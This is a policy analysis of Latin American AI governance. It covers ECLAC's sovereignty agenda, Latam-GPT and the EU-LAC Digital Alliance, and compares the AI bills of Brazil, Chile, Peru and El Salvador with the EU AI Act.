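In an interview with the news agency EFE during the São Paulo conference, Llinás gave the clearest account of what ECLAC means by sovereignty. He said Latin America doesn't have to take part in every stage of AI production, only those where it has the greatest competitive advantages. He thinks it could become a power in applications that raise productivity in particular industries, such as farming. It can also attract data centres because its energy is cheap and clean.

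His condition for the data centres was that countries should have some room to manage the data inside them, not merely provide the land. For Llinás, sovereignty means that a country can make informed decisions when it buys technology and has ways to avoid becoming dependent on its AI suppliers. "Having multiple technology partners is the way forward for the region," he said.

This definition is modest and probably realistic. ECLAC isn't asking governments to pay for the whole chain from chips to finished applications, which few in the region could do. But having several suppliers reduces dependence only if a customer can switch between them. A ministry that keeps its tax records with one cloud company and its health records with another may still be unable to leave either. Contracts, data formats and trained staff matter at least as much as the number of suppliers, and small countries have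 the least bargaining power over all three.

The range of partners is also narrower in practice than the principle suggests. Of the 37 panellists at the 2024 conference, six came from European institutions, agencies or projects, and three from the US State Department, Google and Amazon Web Services. None represented a Chinese company or the Chinese government. The list of speakers is only a rough guide to who sells technology to the region, but it shows whom ECLAC brought in to discuss it.

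Llinás also wants Latin America to speak "with one voice" in international forums on AI, despite its ideological differences. ECLAC's *eLAC* (2026), a briefing note from March, likewise argues that other countries are already negotiating standards and principles for AI, and that LAC governments will have more influence if they develop common positions. The eLAC rules already allow the agenda's presiding officers to represent it in this way in other international organisations after consulting all the members, a task that Brazil now leads.

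It is less clear what positions the members would take together. Argentina was not among the 22 LAC countries at the 2024 conference, and at the CELAC-EU summit a year later leaders upheld each state's right to choose its own technology policies. Agreement on access to computing seems achievable, since nearly every government wants more of it, but agreement on how strictly to regulate AI looks much more difficult.

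### Latam-GPT

The best-known attempt to build AI for the region is Latam-GPT, an open language model. CENIA, the Chilean research centre that also produces the AI index, leads the project, and more than 30 institutions across the region have joined it. They want a model that handles Latin American history, culture and usage better than models trained mostly on English text.

The project had several partners from the start, including two important American ones. Amazon Web Services and CAF, the region's development bank, supported it, and the developers built on Llama, a family of models that Meta publishes for others to adapt. The region chose the purpose and gathered the data, while US companies supplied the underlying model and some of the computing.

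This independence is weaker than the name might suggest, but still worth having. CENIA can keep and modify its copy of the model whatever Meta does next, but it is less protected when it needs a newer base model or much more computing time. Europe could help as an additional partner if the Alliance's supercomputing network gives Latin American developers an alternative to commercial clouds.

### Other forums with similar aims

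Latin American and Caribbean governments already discuss AI policy in several forums, which complicates efforts to take a common position. UNESCO and CAF bring ministers together on the ethics of AI, a process that led to the Montevideo Declaration in October 2024, a month before governments adopted eLAC2026. An Ibero-American AI alliance followed in November 2026. The Ibero-American community includes Spain and Portugal, which are outside the region, and excludes the English-speaking Caribbean.

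These forums cover some of the same topics. Twenty countries agreed on a regional plan for ethical AI that includes a new expert group to combat disinformation, as the news site SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. eLAC2026 also has a dedicated objective on disinformation, and both texts cover ethical principles for AI. Governments called for better coordination in July 2025.

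Some overlap does little harm because the partners offer different things. UNESCO has expertise in ethics, CAF can lend money, and ECLAC has statistics and a permanent secretariat. The extra work falls mostly on small administrations, where the same few officials may have to prepare for every meeting. These governments also signed up for the most activities in the Digital Alliance, which adds another set of meetings.

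### Doubts about Europe as a partner

The argument against relying on one supplier also applies to European suppliers. Campaign groups including Oxfam and Eurodad have criticised Global Gateway for putting the interests of European companies ahead of development. Within the Alliance, the commercial interest is easiest to see in the Digital Accelerator.

The EU doesn't hide this interest. It presents Global Gateway as investment that should benefit both sides, and the Accelerator is open to companies from both regions. LAC governments also help lead each of the Alliance's themes and may ignore any activity they don't want, which answers the charge that Europe imposes its agenda. This answer is less convincing on funding, because governments that decline a project can't make the EU pay for a different one.

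Brazil's recent policy suggests that governments don't have to choose between the two approaches. It entered a digital partnership with the EU in June 2026, and six months later it hosted the conference that made digital sovereignty a regional priority. Brazil can do both partly because it is large. Its planned spending alongside the Alliance's supercomputing network exceeds the EU's, so it has some influence over what the network does. Grenada or Belize could sign a similar agreement with the EU but would have much less influence over the result.

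### Who decides and who owns

Supporters of both approaches want more computing power, better skills, AI rules that protect rights and less dependence on a few companies. They disagree about who should set the priorities. Only LAC governments adopt the eLAC agenda. Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain attended the 2024 conference because they belong to ECLAC, but they are not members of the conference, which adopts the agenda. In the Alliance, the EU and LAC sides choose subjects together, and European institutions provide much of the money.

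The formal difference is larger than the practical one, because eLAC2026 has no budget of its own. Its 38 objectives cover almost everything a digital ministry might do, and those that advance will probably be the ones a national treasury, a development bank or a foreign partner agrees to fund. This gives outsiders a lot of room to choose among the agenda's priorities.

The other disagreement is about ownership of computing and data. The Alliance's supercomputing project should give Latin American researchers more time on European machines, which is faster and cheaper than building new ones. Llinás would rather see LAC countries work together on their own computing networks, the part of the industry where he expects the most revenue. However, locating equipment in the region would not guarantee control over the data. If a foreign company owns a data centre in Chile or Brazil, the host country's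 control depends on its laws and the contract it negotiated. Much the same is true for a Latin American research team whose data are on a computer in Barcelona.

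## How far European law has shaped AI rules in the region

Officials in the Digital Alliance want the AI rules of the two regions to converge, and to some extent they have. But much of the European influence on Latin America's best-known AI bills predates the Alliance's first AI dialogue in March 2024. Legislators in Brazil and Chile began borrowing from the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. Neither country has passed its bill, and Chile's current government wants to remove much of what came from Europe.

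### The AI Act and its new timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm.

- The Act prohibits a few uses, including social scoring (rating people's behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment), harmful manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
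- High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loan applications. Companies that supply these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- Some other systems carry only duties of transparency. A chatbot, for example, must make clear that it is a machine.
- Most remaining uses face few or no new duties.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training material and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

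The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), six days before the original deadline.

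The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems sold on their own and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could apply the rules. The Omnibus kept the Act's risk-based approach. It also added new prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

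### Companies, legislatures and officials

EU rules can spread abroad without any foreign legislature acting. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, in which a company changes its product to meet EU rules and then finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI on the EU market, including Latin American exporters.

It is doubtful how far companies will apply the EU's AI rules outside Europe. A developer trains a general-purpose model once, so duties that affect training may well spread with the model. But a bank can use one system for loans in Madrid and another in Lima. The EU's duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet, so companies have had limited reason to adopt them elsewhere. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison by the Brazilian law firm Barbieri Advogados, advises companies active in both markets to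 start with the EU's rules, because these would cover most of what Brazil's bill requires. This is sensible advice, but we don't know from the comparison how many companies follow it.

Legislatures can also copy the text of European law, which is the other form of the Brussels effect. They can do this without contact with European officials, because the Commission's proposal for the AI Act has been public since 2021.

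A third possibility is that officials learn from one another. The Alliance's dialogues gave them the opportunity, and the Santiago list included offers of workshops on the Act and help with drafting. A stocktaking session in Santiago also included an overview of the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, according to EEAS's *Takeaways of the EU LAC Digital Policy Dialogues* (2025). None of these meetings can explain the design of a bill from 2023. They may have influenced later texts, but that influence is difficult to separate from everything else that officials read and heard.

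### Data protection as a precedent

The EU has more leverage over data protection because it can offer easier data transfers in return. If the Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, it can issue an "adequacy decision", which lets companies send data there without extra safeguards. Argentina obtained one in 2003, Uruguay in 2012 and Brazil in January 2026, a few months before Brazil entered its digital partnership with the EU.

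Barbieri Advogados note that Brazil deliberately modelled its 2018 data protection law on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Copying the AI Act brings no comparable benefit, because a Brazilian company that wants to sell a high-risk system in Europe will have to comply with the Act whatever Brazilian law requires.

Data protection law has prepared governments for AI law by giving them experience with impact assessments and automated decisions, and by creating authorities that could also oversee AI. Many of these authorities met at the Alliance's data governance dialogue in Montevideo on 30 September and 1 October 2024. FIIAPP's *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act Could Inspire Regulation in Latin America* (2024) lists participants from eight Latin American and Caribbean countries, as well as Spain, Croatia and Slovenia. They discussed the independence of data authorities,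 data transfers between countries, and AI systems that use personal data.

FIIAPP, which organised the meeting with Uruguay's digital government agency, expected the AI Act to serve as a reference for the region. But in its account it also cites the OECD's privacy guidelines and Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, so even in this field the common rules come only partly from the EU. A second data dialogue followed in April 2025, although it is not on the list of dialogues the EEAS published that May. In São Paulo in July, the Brazilian, Uruguayan and Spanish data authorities discussed their role in supervising AI.

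### Brazil's bill

Brazil first considered a lighter law. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill that critics said did too little to protect fundamental rights. The Senate instead appointed a commission of jurists in 2022, and Senate staff surveyed AI regulation in more than 30 OECD countries for them. According to Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the jurists examined several proposals and other countries' laws, and their text drew largely on European legislation.

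Brazil's Senate president introduced bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, ten months before the first AI dialogue. The Alliance therefore can't have shaped the bill's original design, but the European Commission's 2021 proposal evidently did.

Later changes are harder to attribute. Brazil asked for the workshops and the drafting help on the Santiago list, and the Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, about a month after that dialogue. By then the committee had added 85 amendments, according to Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). The best-documented late changes have a domestic explanation. On 28 November the senator in charge of the text loosened the duties for high-risk uses and removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* attributes the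 removal of these protections to requests from the national industry confederation.

The bill has been in the Chamber since March 2025. The Chamber's leaders planned a vote for 27 May 2026, but political deadlock, disputes over the text and the electoral calendar prevented it, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). They then postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since.

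### Chile's bill

Chile's legislation combines a bill that deputies introduced in April 2023 with one that President Gabriel Boric's government introduced in May 2024. The deputies' bill came almost a year before the Montevideo AI dialogue, and its title covers AI, "robotics and related technologies", the same combination as in a European Parliament resolution of October 2020. The government's bill came two months after the dialogue, which could have influenced some of the details but probably not the basic design.

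The bill is now in the Senate, which describes it as inspired by the AI Act. In early November 2026 the Senate's science committee unanimously approved it in general, so it can go to the full chamber. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reports that the committee had waited for a replacement text from the government, which did not arrive. The committee set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments.

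The replacement could be very different. José Antonio Kast's government says the existing bill follows European law too closely in its focus on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. It prefers the examples of the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, wants a more flexible law without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She argues that a country that only observes is "a passenger", and that Chile should therefore develop and test AI.

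The finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress all objected to her draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over the cost of a tax break that would let technology companies write off their investments faster. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* that experts outside the government warned the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

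### The two bills compared with the Act

The table compares the Act with the text Brazil's Senate approved and the bill now before Chile's Senate. It draws on Barbieri Advogados, CNN Chile and Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill | Chile's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Prohibited, high, transparency duties, minimal | Excessive (prohibited), high, lower risk | Unacceptable (prohibited), high, limited, no evident risk |
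| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, live facial recognition by police in public (with exceptions), and others | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation, autonomous weapons; limits on facial recognition for public security | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, live biometric recognition in public (with exceptions) |
| High-risk uses | Employment, education, credit, essential services, policing, migration, justice, infrastructure | Similar fields, with autonomous vehicles but without credit scoring | Strict limits in education, employment, health and public order |
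| Main duties | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Algorithmic impact assessment, human oversight, transparency | Heavier duties as the possible harm increases |
| Supervision | National authorities and the AI Office | Data protection authority as coordinator | A supervisory structure with powers to audit and fine |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil | 20,000 monthly tax units, about 1.4 billion pesos |

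Chile's bill is the closer of the two to the EU's AI Act. Like the Act, it has four risk tiers and applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. All three prohibited uses in the table have European counterparts. The tax break in Lincolao's draft has no counterpart in the Act, but it isn't part of the bill.

Brazil's bill departs further from the Act. It has a separate chapter of rights for people affected by AI, including the rights to know they are dealing with an AI system, to have a human decide important matters and to receive an explanation. The Act provides a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but the EU leaves most individual rights to the GDPR and other laws. Barbieri Advogados think the Brazilian chapter could let people go to court without relying on data protection law.

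The bill's prohibition of autonomous weapons has no counterpart in the Act, which excludes military AI. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, reads the bill as allowing prohibitions to be added to its list but not removed, whereas adding a prohibition in the EU requires new legislation, such as the Omnibus.

According to the law firm BMA, the bill as introduced made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for harm even if they were not at fault. The Senate's version is less clear about fault. The Act has no liability rules, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on the subject. The Senate's version also entitles copyright holders to payment when developers train AI on their works, while the Act only requires a summary of the training material and a policy for respecting copyright.

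Another difference that comes from the Americas is the bill's coverage of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a particular group at a disadvantage. Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, praised the bill for including it. The bill's wording closely resembles the definition in the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil has ratified. EU equality law contains a similar idea, but the Brazilian drafters had a source in their own region.

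### Peru and El Salvador

Peru already has rules in force that resemble the Act. It published Law 31814 on 5 July 2023, twelve days before EU and LAC leaders launched their joint declaration on the Alliance. The short law promotes AI for economic and social development and sets out principles, including risk-based safety standards.

Peru set out the details in a regulation of September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. Deadlines for companies and public bodies vary by sector. The regulation separates prohibited uses from high-risk ones, and both lists overlap heavily with the EU's. The text of the EU's AI Act is a more likely source than the Alliance's AI dialogues. The Alliance had held three by September 2025, so they could have contributed, but Peru's government had published a first draft in May 2024, and in Santiago it signed up for further policy dialogues without asking for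 help with drafting.

El Salvador chose lighter regulation. Its AI law of February 2025 relies on incentives, sets up a national agency to promote the technology, and gives developers some protection from liability when other people misuse their systems. The country had signed up for the Alliance's workshops on the AI Act a few months earlier, so interest in learning about European law is weak evidence that a government intends to follow it.

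### Copying, common sources and sovereignty

These texts can be read as evidence that the region has largely adopted the European model. Brazil's and Chile's bills and Peru's regulation all list prohibited and high-risk uses, and the lists are too similar to be a coincidence. Chile's Senate openly acknowledges the European influence.

The other reading is that governments drew on several sources and made their own choices. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which every LAC member government adopted, had already rejected social scoring and mass surveillance. Chile completed UNESCO's AI readiness review before Boric's government presented its bill. The EU itself took its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD. Some of the similarities therefore come from common sources.

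Neither UNESCO nor the OECD had drawn up the EU AI Act's combination of legal tiers, detailed high-risk lists and duties for each type of business. Copying from the Act therefore explains these parts of the region's AI rules better than common sources do, especially in Chile.

In its account of the São Paulo dialogue, the EEAS described Brazil's and Chile's efforts to regulate AI as an exercise of national technological sovereignty. A country can copy a foreign model and still exercise that sovereignty, because its parliament can choose the model freely, change it and later drop it, as Chile's government is now trying to do. The region has also moved less than the texts suggest. Most of its 33 countries have no general AI law, and of the four discussed here, only Peru has European-style rules in force.

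### Rules and the capacity to enforce them

A serious criticism of copying European law is that a country can adopt a law much faster than it can build the institutions to make it work. The EU built the AI Act on decades of experience with data protection and product safety. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began work in 2020 and issued its first significant sanction in 2023. The law firm Barbieri Advogados expects that even if Congress had passed the AI bill in 2026, meaningful enforcement might not have started until 2030 or later.

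Brazil's Senate may also have exceeded its constitutional powers when it chose the ANPD as coordinator, because only the executive may propose laws that create public bodies or give them costly new tasks. The government sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to fix this. Until both bills pass, the ANPD lacks a secure legal basis for the role.

Supporters of the bill can reply that institutions learn by doing, and Brazil has already started. The ANPD has taken action against Meta and the iris-scanning company World. Since March 2026 it has also run a regulatory sandbox with three companies, which are testing a medical assistant, railway management and security for AI agents. TozziniFreire reports that other regulators have also made rules for their own fields. Since August 2026, for instance, Brazil's medical council has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients.

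This reply is partly convincing. Existing regulators know their industries, and Brazil can protect people without waiting for a new agency. But a trial with three volunteers is poor preparation for supervising banks, hospitals and police forces that may not want to cooperate. The problem would be worse in small countries, many of which have far fewer specialists than the ANPD.

### What Europe's delay has changed

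The region's critics of the Act can point to the delay as evidence that the EU itself was not ready to apply its high-risk rules on time. Supporters can answer that the EU changed the dates and added prohibitions but kept the risk tiers. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS also says that the EU kept the risk-based approach.

Little evidence so far suggests that the delay has determined AI policy in the region. News of Chile's change of course came a month after the Omnibus took effect, but the government cited investment and innovation as its reasons. Brazil's bill stalled over domestic disputes and an election.

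Regulators in Brazil, Chile and Peru could use European technical standards to decide what counts as adequate testing or human oversight, but those standards are late. These regulators will also have to wait until at least 2028 to learn much from how European authorities enforce the high-risk rules. Peru's deadlines for some sectors fall before then, so its officials may have to decide what is adequate before European authorities do.
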